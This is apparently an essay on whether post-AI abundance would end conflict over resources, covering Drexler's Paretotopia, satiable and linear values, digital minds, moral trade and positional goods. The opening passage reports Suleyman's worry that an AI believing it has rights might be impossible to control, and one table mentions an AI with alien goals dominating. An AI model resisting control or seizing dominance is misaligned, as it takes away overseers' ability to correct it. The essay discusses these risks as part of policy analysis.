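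Mustafa Suleyman, the head of AI at Microsoft, rejects this. In *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026), he argues that AI systems have no feelings and should have no rights. He thinks consciousness probably depends on a living body. He also accuses Anthropic of circular reasoning, because it trained Claude on a text that expresses uncertainty about Claude's moral status and Claude now expresses the same uncertainty. He adds that a powerful system that believed it had rights might be impossible to control. He has since said that Microsoft would not adopt welfare measures like Anthropic's (EconoTimes, *Microsoft's Suleyman Says Claude Welfare Training Could Make Model Harder to Control*, 2026). In October, Pope Leo XIV warned a meeting of AI scientists that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility (Catholic Culture, *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations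 in guiding AI's development*).

Suleyman is right that Claude's own statements are poor evidence about whether it is conscious, given how Anthropic trained it. But the question remains open, and he accepts that the science of consciousness is unsettled. His argument about control and the Pope's about responsibility instead concern what would happen if people treated AI systems as parties, so both could be correct even if some future system could suffer.

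The way resources are shared could undo abundance altogether. Suppose humanity's resources grew a thousandfold, and eight billion people shared them equally with eight trillion digital minds. Each person would get about as much as the average person has now. Such numbers are plausible because digital minds would be easy to copy. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers how this copying would affect familiar policies. An equal basic income would fall below what a human being needs to survive. An income adjusted for need would go mostly to digital minds, since the money that keeps a person alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year. Maximising total welfare would be even harsher on humans, because digital minds might turn resources into welfare far more efficiently than people do. If everyone complied, humans would hand over everything and die out once they were no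 longer useful.

Voting raises the same problem. If digital minds had votes, anyone who could pay for copies of them could buy an election, and greater wealth would make the copies easier to afford. Bostrom and colleagues see three options: refusing votes to beings that may be like people in every relevant respect, restricting who may create new ones, or accepting that money buys votes.

Animals are a more familiar case of the question of standing. Forethought says over 70 billion land animals are slaughtered in factory farms each year. If animals don't count as parties, a future with many more such farms could be a Pareto improvement. Even if they do count, Drexler's baseline offers them little, because a caged hen is so badly off now that almost no future would make it worse off.

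Future people may have no baseline, because someone who will exist only if a particular plan goes ahead has no earlier position to compare with. The view that morality concerns only people who will exist anyway would imply that nobody has a reason to limit climate change for the sake of later generations, which few accept. The opposite view, that creating new happy lives is good, could give enormous weight to beings who don't yet exist. Waiting for complaints won't settle the question either. Forethought observes that people who never exist cannot object, and that engineers could design digital minds to enjoy a servitude that might still be bad for them.

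### What "almost everyone" leaves out

Drexler's definition of a Paretotopian outcome lets a few people lose. It has to, because requiring that nobody lose would give a veto to every dictator who expected to lose office. But among billions of people, even a small fraction can be a great many. Suppose total resources grew a thousandfold and were divided at random among eight billion people who had started as equals, with every possible division equally likely. Roughly one person in a thousand, or about eight million people, would end up worse off.

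Those eight million people together started with a thousandth of the original resources, so restoring what they lost would take at most a millionth of the new total. Nobody would have to become poorer, and a plan that left millions poorer would be hard to excuse. The remaining losers would mostly be people whose losses were not material, such as a ruler who had to give up power or a believer whose neighbours abandoned the faith. A thousand times as many goods might not compensate them.

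### When any reasonable split is excellent

A defender of Drexler can accept nearly all of this and still reply that whoever loses an argument over fairness would be far richer than before. The right-hand column of the table shows that the same is true of whoever loses from the choice of rule. When each doubling adds equal utility, A's worst result is 6.3 units, more than twelve times what it started with. B does worst when A could secure 600 units alone, but still gets 157 times its starting amount.

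Bostrom and colleagues extend this reply to moral causes. They propose "epsilon-magnanimity" (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity), a policy of satisfying a wide range of values whenever that takes only a minute fraction of all resources. It applies to satiable values, which a limited quantity of resources can satisfy almost completely. As with their extremely rich state, the most important thing is that generosity stays above zero. They suggest that such a policy could arise because many different groups each keep some influence, or because a single dominant power happens to be slightly generous. The policy would also be a sensible hedge for a ruler unsure which values are right.

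The policy applies only to values that nobody opposes except on grounds of cost. Preserving a rare language or paying everyone an income would probably qualify. Forethought notes that a majority could ban what a minority cares about most, and no amount of wealth would then help the minority.

*Sharing the World with Digital Minds* applies similar reasoning to a conflict that looks hopeless. It compares three ways to divide resources: all to humans, all to digital minds that produce welfare extremely efficiently, or 99.99 percent to the digital minds and 0.01 percent to humans. For someone who wants the greatest total welfare, the third option is about 99.99 percent as good as giving the digital minds everything. The paper suggests that ordinary humans might also find it at least 90 percent as good as having everything themselves, because the total resources would be so vast.

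That is a remarkable compromise if the figures hold, but they require far more than a thousandfold expansion. After a thousandfold expansion, 0.01 percent of the total would be a tenth of what humanity has now, and people would break even only at ten-thousandfold. With logarithmic utility, that 0.01 percent reaches 90 percent of the value of the whole only after the total has grown by a factor of 10^40. The estimate therefore seems to rely on human wants being closer to satiable than the logarithm implies, which may well be true of wants for food, housing and health.

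Within those limits, the reply is a good one. Once resources are vast enough, a party whose wants are satiable has little reason to care whether its weight is 1 percent or 10 percent, but strong reason to care that it isn't zero. Abundance therefore makes disputes over how much each party should count much less important, while raising the stakes for anyone who might not count at all. Even a party that gets a small share needs that share to last. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* considers it easier to describe a future that is good for both humans and digital minds than to stop one side from trampling the other later, when digital minds might outnumber humans and think much faster.

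## What about values that always want more?

Some values are satiable, meaning that enough resources can fully satisfy them. Someone who hopes for a warm house, good health and a long retirement has satiable values. Moral values can be satiable too, such as wanting every child to be vaccinated. Linear values can never be fully satisfied, because twice the resources are always twice as good. A total utilitarian, who judges a world by the sum of the well-being in it, has linear values as long as twice the resources can support twice as many happy lives.

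Selfish values can also be linear. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise*, by MacAskill and Moorhouse, gives several examples. One person might think 2,000 years of bliss is twice as good as 1,000, or want as many blissful copies of himself as possible. Another might collect galaxies just to own them, or want ever more shrines to her own image that she knows do nobody any good.

A choice between 500 units for certain and a coin toss for 1,000 or nothing would distinguish the two kinds of values. Someone with linear values is indifferent, while someone satisfied by 10 units takes the 500. Most people probably hold values of both kinds. *Stratified Utopia*, a 2025 essay on the forum LessWrong, describes a similar test. When its author imagines learning that the universe is ten times larger, the part of them that enjoys weekend parties doesn't care. The author admits that this test may mislead,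 since people think about the universe in the abstract and might behave differently if they had to make a real decision about distant galaxies.

### Dividing 1,000 units

Suppose that A and B have 1,000 units to divide, that 10 units satisfy A completely, and that B has linear values. If A takes 10 and B takes 990, A has everything it wants and B has 99 percent of what it would get from owning all 1,000. In this example abundance nearly removes the conflict, as its supporters hope, whereas with only 20 units to divide, giving A its 10 would leave B with only half of the total.

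Now suppose that both have linear values and want incompatible things. A wants land for monasteries, B wants it for wilderness, and no land can be both. An even split of 1,000 units gives each 500, half of what it would have if it owned everything. If the total were ten million units, each would still have half. Both are far better off than when they started, so the expansion is a Pareto improvement. But B loses a percentage point for every one that A gains, and each point is worth more as the total grows. At 1,000 units, a point is 10 units, twenty times what either party had at the beginning.

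### The greed calculation with other utility functions

In the 2018 talk *Paretotopian Goal Alignment*, Drexler measured utility by the logarithm of resources "for illustrative purposes". This choice matters a great deal, so the table repeats his comparison for five utility functions, where q is the quantity of resources a party holds. As before, each party starts with 0.5 units and returns to that amount if it tries to take 90 percent of the total and fails. Only the percentages, not the utility points, can be compared across rows.

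| Utility of q units | Extra utility from 90% instead of half, total 1.5 | The same, total 1,000 | A grab pays if the chance of failure is below: total 1.5 | The same, total 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q (linear) | 0.6 | 400 | 71% | 44% |
| Square root of q | 0.30 | 7.6 | 65% | 26% |
| ln q (Drexler's choice) | 0.59 | 0.59 | 59% | 7.8% |
| −1/q | 0.59 | 0.0009 | 47% | 0.04% |
| q up to 10 units, then no more | 0.6 | 0 | 71% | 0% |

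The function −1/q describes someone who is nearly satiable. Going from 1 unit to 10 raises their utility from −1 to −0.1, and all the wealth in the universe could add only another 0.1. After a thousandfold expansion, they would refuse a grab that had even a 1 in 2,000 chance of failing.

With linear utility, an equal split of 1,000 units is worth a gain of 499.5 and a successful grab is worth 899.5, so the grab is the better bet whenever its chance of failure is below about 44 percent. Further growth hardly changes this threshold, because nine-tenths of any total is 1.8 times as much as half of it. With square-root utility, the threshold levels off at about 25 percent. With logarithmic utility, it keeps falling, but so slowly that a millionfold expansion would only bring it down to 4 percent.

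With more parties, each has a stronger incentive to try for most of the total. If ten equal parties with linear utility share a thousandfold expansion, one of them does better by trying for 90 percent of the total unless the chance of failure is above 89 percent. With logarithmic utility, that threshold was 24 percent.

Linear values also make the victim of a grab more willing to fight back. If A takes 900 units and leaves B with 100, a linear B would resist with only a 20 percent chance of restoring the equal split. If B's values followed −1/q instead, B would need to be 99.6 percent sure of success. Two rivals with linear values are therefore more likely both to attempt a grab and to resist one, and a thousandfold expansion doesn't remove either tendency.

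Drexler told an audience that if you fight over resources in a world of plenty, "you don't get much if you win". This is true for someone whose utility has nearly levelled off, roughly true for someone with logarithmic utility, and false for someone with linear utility. His 2024 article *Paretotopian Goal Alignment* lists satiable desires only among the additional factors that help his case, but the table suggests they are closer to being the main one.

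His argument can hold even if some parties are insatiable. When 10 units satisfy A, a linear B can have 990, more than the 90 percent that a grab was supposed to win. Fighting for the last 10 would be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below 1 percent. The argument does require that most parties with power can be satisfied well before the resources run out, and that the parties with linear values are either few or want different things from one another.

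Satiable wants also help cooperation. Vallstrom (2024) points out that someone who gets little or no benefit from further resources loses almost nothing by giving them away or trading them for a favour. A party that always has a use for more resources has more to lose by doing so.

### What people want once they are rich

People's spending would change as they grew richer, so the argument isn't safe just because most people today want fairly ordinary things. Forethought models people who want comfort first, and then ever more of something else, as having utility f(x) + y. Here x is spending on comforts, y is spending on a linear goal such as a moral cause, and f rises more and more slowly.

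Suppose a woman gets 100 × ln x points from spending x thousand dollars a year on herself, and one point from every thousand she gives to the cause. Each extra thousand she spends on herself is worth less than the last, and beyond $100,000 it is worth less than one point, so she gives away everything above that. On $100,000 a year she gives nothing, on $1 million she gives 90 percent, and on $100 million she gives 99.9 percent. She values the cause equally at every income, but it affects her spending only when she has more than $100,000.

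Forethought expects wealth to increase the share of resources that people spend altruistically. It is more confident that most resources would go to whichever preferences satiate most slowly, and these may not be altruistic. The woman's y could stand for shrines, copies of herself or the glory of one particular ideology. It could also stand for outdoing a rival, which is a special kind of linear want.

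Forethought takes how much wealthy people give today as a weak sign that much greater wealth wouldn't make people much more generous. Billionaires hold about $16 trillion, which would bring in $800 billion a year at a real return of 5 percent. They give away around $50 billion a year, or about 6 percent of that income. Within rich countries, wealthier people may even give a smaller share than others.

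The figures on billionaires' giving are weak evidence. According to a footnote, philanthropy makes up perhaps 20 to 50 percent of what billionaires spend, because they probably reinvest most of their income. Someone who reinvests may want to keep control of a company or to give the money away later, and we can't tell which from the figures. Total giving is also hard to measure, and Forethought estimated it partly by assuming that billionaires give the same share of their wealth as other very rich people. But the figures are still some evidence against the idea that anyone with hundreds of times more money than they can enjoy will promptly turn to helping others.

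Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal*, a later article by Davidson, MacAskill and Taylor, considers the possibility that people will keep dividing their spending between comforts and good causes in the same proportions as they get richer. People today seem to spend a roughly fixed fraction of their income on good causes, and they rarely change how much they give when they learn that some charities achieve far more per dollar than others. A person whose utility is logarithmic in both comforts and causes would behave this way at any level of wealth. If people stay like that, most of the world's resources won't go to linear wants, even with abundance.

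The article nevertheless finds it plausible that linear preferences would come to dominate, partly through trade. People with satiable wants would prefer a guaranteed share of resources near Earth to a larger but riskier claim on distant space, which aliens might already occupy. They would sell their distant claims to people with linear values. Both sides would be happy with these sales, but the buyers would end up owning nearly everything. Growth might therefore settle the easiest conflicts and leave most resources with people whose wants are never satisfied.

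### Moral trade

The usual reply is that people with different values can trade. Ord (2015), in *Moral Trade*, gave the original account of how this could work for moral disagreements. In one of his examples, Victoria is a vegetarian who cares a great deal about animals and a little about poverty. Paul gives a tenth of his income to the world's poor and sees nothing wrong with eating meat, but could give it up fairly easily. They agree that Paul will become a vegetarian and Victoria will give 1 percent of her income to fight poverty. Each makes a small sacrifice and thinks the world is better for the trade, even though neither has changed the other's mind.

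Trade can work even between people who are directly opposed. Rebecca plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun rights, and Christopher plans to give $1,000 to a campaign for gun control. The two gifts would largely cancel out, so they agree to give both to Oxfam, a charity they both like. The trade can still make sense if they disagree about some of the facts. If each thinks their own side spends money twice as effectively as the other, each would expect the two campaign gifts to have the same net effect as giving about $500 to their own side alone. The trade sends $2,000 to Oxfam instead, so each should still agree to it if a dollar to Oxfam does more than a quarter as much good as a dollar to their own campaign.

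Ord defines moral trade as any trade made possible by differences in the parties' moral views, so it also covers Victoria paying a stranger to stop eating meat. Nobody accepts a deal they consider worse than the default, which is what would happen without a trade. The default plays the role of the disagreement point in bargaining theory. Ord leaves the parties to negotiate which of the deals better than the default to choose, but he shows how they can make more deals possible. If two people could achieve more by working together, but each slightly prefers working alone to joining the other's project, they can toss a coin to decide which project to share, or one can pay the other by redirecting some charitable gifts.

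Deals like these are rare in practice, and Ord blames a lack of trust. Victoria has to believe that Paul has given up meat, which Ord calls factual trust. She also needs counterfactual trust, the belief that Paul wouldn't have given it up anyway. Contracts and deposits can help with factual trust but not counterfactual trust, since even Paul may not know what he would have done. Such deals could also lead someone who doesn't care about animals to start eating meat in the hope of being paid to stop. Another problem is that a third party may think a deal is terrible even if both participants are happy with it.

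People have tried such trades on a larger scale. In the American presidential elections of 2000 and 2004, websites helped voters in different states swap votes. In 2000, for example, a Ralph Nader supporter in a closely fought state could vote for Al Gore while a Gore supporter elsewhere voted for Nader. A federal appeals court later found such swaps lawful. Repledge, a site set up before the 2012 election, was meant to match donations to the two main parties and send the money to charity instead, but it closed before making any trades. Ord thinks the gains from such trades could be large, though probably not as large as those from ordinary trade.

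Superintelligence could remove some of these obstacles. Forethought expects it to make contracts iron-clad and to give everyone tireless delegates who search for deals. That would largely solve the problem of factual trust, and good enough predictions of human behaviour might ease the other problem. But greater wealth doesn't obviously help. Victoria has something to offer Paul only because there are still poor people. If abundance ended poverty, she would have to find something else he wanted and could not already afford.

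### Deals between people with linear values

The monasteries and the wilderness show how little trade may achieve when both sides have linear values. Forethought's best hope for such cases is a "hybrid good", a single use of resources that serves two views at once. Its example is a society whose members are both very blissful and very wise, which might satisfy both people who care only about pleasure and those who care mainly about wisdom. Suppose each side finds such a society 90 percent as good, unit for unit, as the one it would have built alone. Using all 1,000 units this way gives each side 90 percent of what it wants, compared with 50 percent from an even split. If each side found it less than half as good, both would do better to split the resources.

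Forethought doubts that many such goods exist for people with linear values. Whatever produces the most value per unit on one view is likely to be very specific, and close to worthless on another. Even a perfect hybrid could only double what two equal parties get, from 50 percent each to 100. *Moral public goods are a big deal* points out that a hundredfold gain would require a hundred groups to find one thing that was nearly ideal for all of them.

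So people whose views look alike may gain least from trade. In Forethought's example, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, and no act of worship can honour both. Claudia cares mainly about the environment. Annie probably has more to gain from a deal with Claudia than from one with Bob, because she and Claudia care about different things. Better education, or advice from superintelligent AI, could therefore bring people's views closer together and still leave them with less to trade, if they come to agree on what matters but not on what to do about it.

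A more promising kind of deal involves something that everyone values a little. Forethought imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with happy civilisations that all of them value. They value their own simulations a thousand times as highly as the civilisations and don't value anyone else's simulations at all. Without a deal, everyone chooses simulations of themselves. If they all agree to choose civilisations instead, each gives up one galaxy worth 1,000 points and gets a million worth one point apiece, so everyone is a thousand times better off. People with linear values can therefore gain from a deal like this if enough of them share a second goal.

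But each owner would do even better if the other 999,999 switched and they did not. Forethought looked for a voluntary contract that would prevent this and did not find a reliable one. A contract that needs everyone's signature fails if one person refuses. If 90 percent is enough, each person can hope that enough others will sign. People might even alter their own minds to stop caring about the shared goal, so that nobody would ask them to contribute. Forethought therefore puts most of its hope in governments that tax everyone and pay for what people vote for. That may well be the best available answer, but it still requires an aggregation rule, since somebody has to decide which goals count as shared and how to count the votes.

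### Nearby and distant galaxies

Prospects are much better when people want different resources, and space may provide them. Forethought supposes that most people hold common-sense views about a good future and that a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could turn the Milky Way into their kind of utopia while the utilitarians took every other galaxy within reach. As in the case of 10 and 990 units, both groups would get nearly everything they wanted, because a single galaxy is enough for the majority.

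*Stratified Utopia* imagines a future based on this idea. It contrasts "mundane" values, which concern the near future and physical places and can be satisfied with human-scale quantities, with "exotic" values, which are linear and give equal weight to all times. People with mundane values would get the resources near Earth, and those with exotic values would get the distant galaxies, in concentric layers. The innermost layer would look like the present world without factory farming or extreme poverty, while the outermost might contain nothing we would recognise as a mind.

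In the essay's small bargaining model, one side values all the nearby resources at 100 points and all the distant ones at 1 point, and the other side values them the opposite way round. If each begins with half of everything, each has 50.5 points. If they then trade so that the first side owns everything nearby and the second owns everything distant, each has 100 points out of a possible 101. Nash bargaining and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule both select this outcome. The model shows that two parties with linear values, who always want more, can each get almost everything they value if they care about different things.

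The author gives the arrangement about a 5 percent chance of coming about, which is the product of rough probabilities for four premises.

| Premise | What has to happen | Probability | One way it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Efficient allocation | Resources go to whoever values them most, whether through trade, bargaining, war or the choice of a single ruler | 75% | Humanity dies out first |
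| Value composition | Mundane and exotic values have similar influence at the time of the division | 50% | One group, or an AI with alien goals, dominates |
| Resource compatibility | People with mundane values still want mainly what is nearby | 45% | They tell AI systems to make them as much money as possible |
| Persistence | The division lasts | 30% | Agreements made today do not bind the far future |

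The author calls multiplying the probabilities naive, and it is valid only if each one assumes that the earlier premises hold. The third premise, that ordinary wants will stay satiable, matters most for the hope that abundance ends conflict, and the author thinks it slightly more likely to fail than to hold. Many less tidy arrangements could also give most people most of what they want, so the low product does not estimate the chance that abundance would ease conflict in general.

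One reader objected in the comments that the essay starts from an attractive future and works back to reasons for expecting it, which the author conceded was fair. The reader also thought a real war over values would end with the winner taking everything, and that some people's ideal worlds are worse than nothing to others. Someone who sees wild nature as full of suffering and someone who would find life in an AI-managed environment a kind of torture can't both be content, wherever the boundary runs. The author replied that people who worry about suffering in nature usually care about its total amount, and so would care far more about distant galaxies than about Earth. The author acknowledged that this is a claim about the values people happen to hold, and the essay offers little evidence for it. The author also accepted that rival claims to a single holy site would defeat the scheme.

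"Exotic values" covers many different views, and their holders would also compete with each other for the galaxies in the outer shells. If ten such groups had equal claims and wanted incompatible things, each would get about a tenth of what it wanted, however many galaxies there were.

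## Can abundance satisfy the wish to have more than others?

Some wants depend on what other people have, so more goods for everyone may not satisfy them. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes distinguished absolute needs from relative ones. People feel absolute needs, such as hunger, whatever their neighbours' situation. They feel relative needs only if satisfying them makes them feel superior to their neighbours. Keynes predicted that the standard of life in the leading countries would rise four- to eightfold within a century, and he thought people's absolute needs might be satisfied by around then. But he wrote that relative needs "may indeed be insatiable", since they rise with the general standard of life.

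Keynes still concluded that humanity was on the way to solving its economic problem, which follows only if relative needs don't matter much. He hoped those needs would weaken. Once piling up wealth was no longer socially important, he wrote, people would see the love of money as a "somewhat disgusting morbidity".

### Sites, offices and ranks

The term "positional good" comes from *Social Limits to Growth*, a 1976 book by the economist Fred Hirsch. Hirsch never defined it clearly, but Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that he meant scarce goods whose supply can't grow much without spoiling them. Most economists now use a later definition from the economist Robert Frank, under which a good is positional if its worth to its owner depends on how it compares with what others have. A beach is positional in Hirsch's sense because coastline is limited, even if nobody there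 cares what anyone else owns, but it is positional in Frank's sense only if part of the pleasure is having a better beach than other people.

The supply of some goods is hard to increase, for several reasons. Particular sites and old paintings are physically limited. With superintelligence, engineers could build new coastline or copy a Rembrandt so well that no one could see the difference, but this wouldn't satisfy someone who wants a particular hill or the original canvas. Social rules limit the number of political offices. A country could have more presidents if it split into smaller countries, but each would govern fewer people, and Hirsch thought people enjoy shared leadership less than sole leadership. No invention can make high rank available to everyone, because two people can't each rank above the other.

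When the supply of a good can't expand, who gets it depends on relative wealth. Suppose one house in ten in a town has a sea view and everyone wants one. The richest tenth will own those houses. If everyone becomes 1,000 times richer, the price rises and the same families stay where they are. But a family that becomes only 500 times richer while the rest become 1,000 times richer may lose its view, even if it never cared about status.

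Hirsch's political conclusion contradicts Drexler's. As long as growth was meeting basic needs, everyone could gain and people worried less about who gained most. Once they had food, clothing and shelter, they began to want suburban land, superior jobs and status symbols, which growth could not supply to everyone. He feared that conflict over distribution would then "displace Smithian harmony by Hobbesian strife", meaning that a struggle of each against all would replace mutual gain.

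Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, objects that Hirsch's definition is far too broad, and that Hirsch never shows why a shortage of holiday homes in the Hamptons is a problem to solve rather than a fact of life. The second objection is fair as a point about happiness, since most people manage without such a home. It is weaker against the claim about conflict, because people can fight over a shortage even if it is a fact of life.

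### When the average rises faster

Suppose three people are ranked first, second and third in wealth, and each cares only about their own place. If people who tie split the places between them, the places always add up to six, so one person can gain only if another loses. Making all three a thousand times richer would leave them exactly as satisfied as before. The exception is people who dislike having anyone above them but don't need anyone below. Equality would satisfy all of them at any level of wealth.

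Hardly anyone cares only about rank. Suppose a woman values both her own wealth and how it compares with the average, so that her utility is ln(own wealth) + k ln(own wealth ÷ average wealth), where k is the weight she puts on relative wealth. If average wealth grows 1,000-fold and hers grows 500-fold, she gains ln 500, or 6.21, from being richer and loses k × ln 2, or 0.69k, because her relative wealth has halved. She is worse off only if k exceeds about 9. More growth helps her, because each further doubling of average wealth raises that threshold by one if her relative wealth still only halves.

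A person who falls further behind can end up worse off even if she cares much less about how her wealth compares with others'. The table shows the smallest rise in her own wealth that leaves her no worse off when average wealth rises a thousandfold. The last column applies if, beyond ten times her present wealth, more money benefits her only by improving her position relative to others.

| Weight on relative wealth (k) | Smallest rise she needs, if absolute wealth always adds utility | Smallest rise she needs, if absolute wealth stops adding utility at ten times the start |
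|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 times | 10 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 100 times |
| 2 | 100 times | 316 times |
| 9 | 501 times | 774 times |

Once the value of absolute wealth levels off like this, a 500-fold rise makes her worse off if k is above 3.3, rather than above 9, and further growth no longer raises that threshold. From then on, any fall in her wealth relative to the average makes her worse off overall, however small k is.

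This is a problem for Drexler's argument, which worked best for people with satiable wants. If such a person also cares about relative wealth, then once he has all the comfort he can use, more comfort can't make up for falling behind. Suppose that A and B again start with 0.5 units each, that A gains no further comfort beyond ten times his starting wealth, and that A's k is 1. After a thousandfold expansion, taking 90 percent would put A at 1.8 times the average. If a failed attempt returns both parties to their starting amounts, A is better off trying whenever the chance of failure is below 20 percent. If A didn't care about relative wealth, he would not accept any risk of failure.

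### What people say they would choose

So the size of k matters, and surveys give a rough idea of it. In the best-known one, published in 1998, Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked Americans, many of them students, to choose between pairs of imaginary worlds with the same prices. In one pair, the respondent earns $50,000 in the first world while others earn $25,000, and $100,000 in the second while others earn $200,000. About half chose the smaller income. Under the formula above, a person who finds the two worlds equally good has a k of exactly 0.5, so about half of the respondents had a k higher than that.

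Most such people would feel clearly better off if their wealth rose 500-fold while the average rose a thousandfold. If their own wealth rose only tenfold with the same rise in the average, about half would feel worse off than they do now. This is a long extrapolation from incomes that differ by a factor of two or four to ones that differ by a factor of a hundred. Choosing an imaginary world also requires no real sacrifice.

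Frank (2005), in *Positional Externalities Cause Large and Preventable Welfare Losses*, uses a similar pair of questions to argue that comparison matters more for some goods than for others. He reports that most people would rather have a 3,000-square-foot house when others have 2,000 square feet than a 4,000-square-foot house when others have 6,000. But most would also rather have four weeks of holiday when others have six than two weeks when others have one. Frank concludes that housing is positional and holidays are not. His numbers don't establish this, because ranking higher means giving up a quarter of the floor space in the first question and half of the holiday in the second. Someone with a k of 0.5 for both goods would give the same answers as most people.

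Surveys that cover many goods support his distinction better. The economist Robin Hanson quotes the main results in *Mea Culpa*. In 1998 Solnick and Hemenway found attractiveness and intelligence among the most positional goods and vacation time the least. In their 2005 survey, health and safety were among the least positional, and age, gender and income had no significant effect on people's answers. Another survey Hanson quotes found that women care more about relative income than men do, so it is unclear who cares most. *Do You Enjoy Having More Than Others?* (Carlsson, Johansson‐Stenman and Martinsson, 2007) also found that comparison mattered more for cars than for free time.

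The results on health are encouraging for abundance, since a cure for cancer is worth having even if everyone else gets it too. The results on looks and intelligence are less encouraging, because superintelligence might well improve both for everyone. Hemenway told Harvard Magazine that if cosmetic surgery made everybody better-looking, it isn't clear that people would be happier. After a later survey, Solnick suggested that Americans want to be "just ahead of the Joneses", according to the University of Vermont. If two neighbours each want to be ahead of the other, abundance can't satisfy them both.

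### Paying more because others can't buy

Imas and Madarász (2023), in *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion*, used real money to test whether people would pay more for something when others couldn't have it. They offered a custom T-shirt to 118 people in a university laboratory, under rules that made it best for each person to name the highest price they would pay. In some sessions, the experimenter rolled a die in front of the group to decide who would lose the chance to buy. There were enough shirts for everyone, so excluding one person didn't help another get one. The median offer was $2.50 when everyone could buy and $5 when some could not.

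Meeting face to face may have encouraged people to show off, so Imas and Madarász ran two further experiments online and anonymously, using a print of a painting by one of them. In one, 446 people offered a price for the print, knowing that a coin toss might exclude one, two or three others from buying it. Among those who knew that the others wanted the print at least as much as they did, offers averaged $3.67 when one person might be excluded and 68 cents more when three might be. Offers did not rise among those who knew that the others wanted it less. In the other experiment, the median offer from 100 people rose from $4 to $6 if 40 of them would be unable to buy.

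In his 2026 essay *What will be scarce?*, Imas slightly overstates this result. He writes that willingness to pay roughly doubled and that the subjects were anonymous, but it doubled in the laboratory, and the anonymous group's median rose by 50%.

These are small sums for trivial objects, and people differ. In the coin experiment, 51 percent of those with keen rivals offered more as the number of people at risk of being shut out rose, 29 percent didn't change their offer and 20 percent offered less. For about half of them, then, printing enough copies for everyone would have removed part of what they were paying for. Shutting people out added value only if they might have wanted the print more than the buyer did, and there might be fewer such people in a world where everyone already owned pictures they loved.

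### What would stay scarce

Imas and Graelin Mandel later studied whether AI-made goods can satisfy this taste for exclusivity. People bid for art prints that differed in how much AI had contributed. Having only one copy instead of many raised the value of human-made work by 44 percent, but that of AI-made work by only 21 percent. Imas explains the difference by suggesting that people think anyone could reproduce AI art, however few copies exist.

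Other experiments gave less clear results. In one exercise that Columbia Business School describes, participants valued art with an AI label 62 percent less than art with a human label. But the human label raised a work's value only when people saw it next to AI-labelled work. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people a short story labelled as written by a human or by AI, and asked how much money or work they would give to finish reading it. Porter (2025), in *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?*, reports their conclusion that many people who say they value human writing seem unwilling to pay extra for it. Perhaps exclusivity matters more for a picture people hang on the wall than for a story they read and forget.

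Imas predicts from these tastes that, as machines make most goods cheap, people will spend more on things whose value depends on the human who provides them, including teaching, nursing, hospitality and craftwork. He bases this on the history of farming. About 40 percent of American workers farmed in 1900, and fewer than 2 percent do now, because people can eat only so much and spent their extra income on other things. He cites a 2021 paper by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who estimate that rising incomes account for over 75 percent of such shifts between sectors and changes in relative prices account for the rest. Imas thinks that wants based on comparison will grow especially fast as incomes rise, because they are hard to satisfy.

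The economist Philip Trammell replied that inventors keep finding new things for people to buy. The rich have spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, he argued, yet people are now hundreds of times richer and still spend almost nothing on them. Imas answers that performers are too narrow an example, since care, education, hospitality and similar work employ nearly 50 million people in the United States. He is also cautious about such predictions, and told the Dwarkesh Podcast that economists have been "famously terrible at forecasting".

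The 75 percent figure shows that people want different things as they grow richer, not that they want to be superior. A patient may prefer a human nurse for her kindness and be glad if every other patient has one too. But the supply of human attention is limited, and machines can't increase it. If everyone wanted ten full-time human attendants, at most one person in eleven could have them, and who did would probably depend on relative wealth.

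### Do richer neighbours make people unhappy?

Most of this matters only if relative income has a large effect on how people's lives go, and Frank argues that it does. He reports that average happiness within a country tends to stay much the same through long periods of growth, although at any one time richer people are a good deal happier than poorer ones. We would expect this pattern if people judged their incomes against each other's. Researchers who followed the same people over time also found that they were less happy where their neighbours earned more, and differences in who moves to rich areas did not seem to explain this. Another study found that women whose sister's husband earned more than their own husband were 16 to 25 percent more likely than others to look for paid work.

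*The Mcmansion Effect* adds evidence from three million suburban houses in the United States. When builders put up very large houses in a county, other homeowners there became less satisfied with their own homes, though not with their neighbourhoods. The effect appeared only when the big houses were easy to see from the road.

The flat national averages are the weakest part of this case. In 2008 the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers reported that people in richer countries are more satisfied with their lives, and that satisfaction tends to rise as countries grow richer. That would be hard to explain if only relative income mattered. Where the averages are flat, the reason may be that people get used to what they have, or change their idea of what a score of eight out of ten means. The evidence on neighbours is better, but being dissatisfied with a house is not the same as being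 unhappy with life, and most of the clear results come from rich Western countries. On balance, relative income seems to matter in those countries, but it is not the only thing that does.

Whether abundance can satisfy the wish to have more than others depends largely on why people have that wish. Frank's practical explanation is that many important rewards go to those who keep up. An American family that spends less than its neighbours on housing, for example, ends up near a worse school. Abundance could remove that reason by making every school excellent, and k might then fall. His evolutionary explanation is that even in severe famines there was some food, and those with relatively more got it, so natural selection favoured people who cared about their rank. In that case the wish could persist after the scarcity that produced it ends, as the taste for sugar has.

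### Freezing, limiting or multiplying the ranks

The simplest way to protect everyone's standing is to let all wealth rise by the same factor. Relative wealth then stays the same, and everyone gains ln 1,000 from a thousandfold expansion, whatever their k. Drexler's example of billionaires with starships describes such a world.

A strong wish for status would also leave fewer divisions that both parties would accept. Without it, 99.9 percent of the possible divisions of 1,000 units left both A and B better off. If both have a k of 1, each needs at least 16 units, and 97 percent of divisions still qualify. If k is 9, each needs about 250, and only half qualify. As k rises further, the acceptable divisions get closer to the one that keeps the parties' present proportions. Settling on that division might end the argument over shares, but it would make today's ranking permanent. People who think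 those above them got there unfairly have little reason to accept that.

Frank is more concerned with the waste. He compares the competition for bigger houses to an arms race, in which each country spends more and none becomes safer. The median size of a new American house grew from under 1,600 square feet in 1980 to over 2,100 in 2001, while the median earner's income rose only modestly. Frank attributes part of this growth in house size to top earners, whose larger houses changed what everyone below them considered acceptable. If all the competitors cut back together, they could keep their ranks and spend the savings on something else.

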